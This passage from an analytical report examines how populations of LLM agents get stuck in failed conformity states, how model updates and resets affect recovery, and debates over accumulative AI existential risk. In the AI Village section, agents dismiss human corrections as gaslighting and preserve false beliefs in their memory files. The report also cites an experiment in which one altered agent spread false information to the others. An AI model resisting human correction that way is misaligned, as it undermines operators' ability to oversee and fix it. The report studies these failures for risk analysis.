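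Real models differ enough that replacing agents could either free a stuck population or make a population more likely to get stuck. On the gender question, Gemma 3 27B populations could get stuck and Llama 3.1 8B populations could not, so putting Llama agents into a stuck Gemma population should free it, although De Marzo and colleagues did not try this. Upgrading to a larger model in the same family could have the opposite effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger model conformed considerably more than the smaller one and had much weaker biases, and both changes favour a second stable state. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, the larger model conformed somewhat more but also had slightly stronger biases, so the net effect could go either way.

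Switching to another supplier's model is a poor remedy for a shared bias, because the new model may be biased in the same direction. Across the opinion pairs, the biases of most of the nine models were positively correlated, probably because developers train them on overlapping texts.

The operator may also replace the agents gradually. In the example, suppose the new agents have a bias of 0.20 and the old ones 0.05, and all read the same list. When half the agents are new, support for the first opinion has risen only from 9% to about 17%. The failed state disappears when the new agents make up about 56% of the population. An operator who stopped halfway would probably conclude, wrongly, that the new model did not help.

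An update can also cause a collapse that reversing the update does not repair. Suppose the healthy population, at 94% support, receives a faulty model with a bias of 0.20 towards the second opinion. Support falls below 42% by the time each agent has replied about nine times. If the operator then restores the old model but not the old list of opinions, support settles at 9%.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and co-workers, suggests that regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses set limits. Returning to the earlier model is enough only if it happens early or if the operator also restores what the agents read. The report also suggests staggering updates in the most important systems, which would keep one faulty model from reaching every agent at once.

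Models with similar abilities can also produce quite different societies. The report describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%.

Flint and colleagues see a similar dependence in their work on indirect tipping. They used the names of eight emotions as competing conventions and started each trial with agents whose memories contained only the name currently in use. From that starting point, the difficulty of replacing one name with another depends only on the two names and the underlying model. A new model could therefore change the difficulty of all 56 possible transitions, and an operator would have to measure them again.

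### Experiments that would test the premises

Each experiment needs a harmless failure, such as agreement on a wrong but unimportant fact, and a copy of the system that nobody depends on.

| Premise | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | Start copies on opposite sides of a question while they do their normal work, then repeat with agents unable to see one another | All the copies end up in the same state, or they stay apart even when the agents cannot see one another |
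| Survival without the cause | Add manipulative agents, remove them and all their messages, and compare the population with one that never met them | The two populations become alike |
| No escape by chance | Measure the wait in groups of 50, 70 and 90 agents; in the example it should roughly triple at each step | The wait hardly grows with the size of the group |
| No complete reset | Plant a false claim and ask operators who do not know where the agents have stored it to remove it | The claim disappears and does not return |
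| Constant rules | Install the next version of the model in a tipped population and leave everything else alone | Routine updates usually free the population |

The reset experiment is probably the most useful because it tests the operators as well as the agents. Companies can also run it on their own systems without knowing β or h.

### Three populations and three resets

Restarting the agents of De Marzo and colleagues one at a time changes nothing, because they have no memory and already start afresh at every reply. The population stays tipped because each agent reads the others' current opinions. In the example population, about three quarters of the agents would have to answer at the same moment without seeing the list of those opinions for support to pass 42%.

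A single operator who controls the whole system can easily stop everything and clear the list. The failure is then over after one round of replies, so the argument fails for this population. An exception is a population whose model is itself biased towards the failed opinion. It would go straight back to that opinion after a restart, so it needs a different model.

Some populations have no central list that an operator could clear. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* reserves "emergence" for agreement that arises from local incentives alone, with no mechanism that reports the whole group's state. In the naming game, for example, the convention exists only in the agents' memories of their last five meetings, so the operator would have to wipe enough of those memories at once to remove it.

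Restarting an agent resets it less fully if it then reads a shared or inherited record. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents work for eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich followed them as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each session begins with a prompt that includes the agent's memory file. After 40 actions the agent decides what to add to the file, and it summarises the file if the text gets too long. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them.

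The agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting. One agent's history of the Village later described this as the moment when they chose to trust their shared experience over official statements. In another case, an administrator explained that an agent had experienced a real technical fault, but a second agent still recorded the first as "falsely claiming platform issues".

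The Village had no matched control group that started without the false records, so these incidents do not establish two stable states. False beliefs did outlast both the session that produced them and an attempt to correct them, though the agents accepted most human corrections. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a related experiment by Ju and colleagues (2024), who altered one agent so that it treated false information as knowledge. Other agents picked up the information, and it persisted in the store from which they retrieved facts.

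A reset only has to reach enough copies to move the population across the basin boundary. The Village agents wrote many guides and histories that they rarely reread, so a false entry there may do little harm, but the same entry in a memory file enters the prompt at every session. An operator should therefore start with whatever the agents load automatically.

Restoring a backup from before the failure would also work, but would lose any good work done since. Without a backup, the original information may be gone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. Restarting the model could not have brought back the missing facts.

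In the third population, people changed while the agents were failing. Suppose agents assess claims for welfare benefits and slowly adopt a wrong rule. Meanwhile, the agency has dismissed its experienced staff, and claimants have stopped appealing because appeals never succeed. An operator can reset the agents and restore their records in an afternoon, but this doesn't bring back the staff's skills or the claimants' trust. The agency could then remain dependent on the agents, as in Lambiotte's model of skill loss.

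### The boundary decides the answer

As with the lake and the farmland around it, the diagnosis depends on what the system includes. Take a false claim that agents keep repeating after the agent that invented it has gone:

| What the system includes | What is left outside | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | The record, the operator and the users | The record is a driver that has not gone, so the claim's persistence is no evidence of a second stable state |
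| The agents and the record | The operator and the users | The claim may sustain itself, but the operator can end it by restoring both |
| The agents, the record, the operator and the users | Nobody who could step in | The claim lasts if people have stopped checking, or can no longer do the work themselves |

All three rows can describe the same events. In the last row, the operator's decision to reset is part of the system rather than an outside intervention. If the operator learns about the agents mainly from the agents' own reports, a failure can reduce the chance that the operator discovers it. This is another positive feedback, which measuring β and h would not detect.

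The evidence for irreversible failure gets weaker as the system is defined more broadly. For memoryless agents reading a list, experimenters have measured the response curve and observed populations staying tipped. For agents with a shared record, there are field observations and a few experiments. Once the system includes users and institutions, the argument rests on untested models and scenarios. The evidence is therefore strongest for the kind of failure that a restart can most easily reverse.

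### What this means for catastrophic risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns mainly about abrupt shifts and does not claim that they are permanent. A small change, such as the arrival of new agents, can create or destroy attractors, and the speed and density of AI networks may make the resulting instability harder to diagnose. The report also acknowledges that researchers have mostly studied small, abstract games with simple learning systems, and that models of sudden jumps may not closely match complex real events.

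In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. In this report's terms, the accumulation is a press that shrinks the basin of attraction, and the trigger is a pulse. In her example, set in 2040 after years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and distrust prevents governments from responding together.

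She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to last. Her view gets some support from the fact that a worldwide collapse would leave fewer unaffected places to help with recovery. She would still need to identify a feedback that keeps society in the collapsed state, and she describes building and validating models of such feedbacks as a major challenge.

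*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how long a collapse lasts from whether society can recover, since a very long collapse may still be recoverable. It treats widespread institutional damage as only the first step in an argument for existential risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, recalls Nick Bostrom's 2002 point that early choices may determine whether a decline happens, even if the decline takes a long time.

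In a direct reply to Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual social harms, including inequality, lost trust and the decline of the free press, and consider them more important than a sudden AI takeover. They think these harms are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

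Part of the disagreement is about what "existential risk" means. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using the term primarily for human extinction. Kasirzadeh also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A society that stayed dependent on bad AI systems for centuries might meet her definition but not theirs.

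Another criticism is that the physical analogy is loose. Rocha and colleagues observe that terms such as "tipping point" and "basin of attraction" have precise mathematical meanings, but later writers sometimes use them as metaphors. A single tipping point also assumes one quantity of interest and one driver, whereas a society has many of both. The criticism is weak against the conformity experiments, where the fitted formula predicted what groups would do, but much stronger against the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh compares a society at its threshold to glass that shatters under pressure, but leaves the detailed mathematics aside.

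The two sides differ less on what to do. Kasirzadeh wants oversight bodies for different sectors to share data so they can see when separate harms begin to reinforce one another. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience so society can cope with developments nobody predicted. For an organisation that relies on AI agents, either approach would mean keeping people who can still do the work and practising a full reset.
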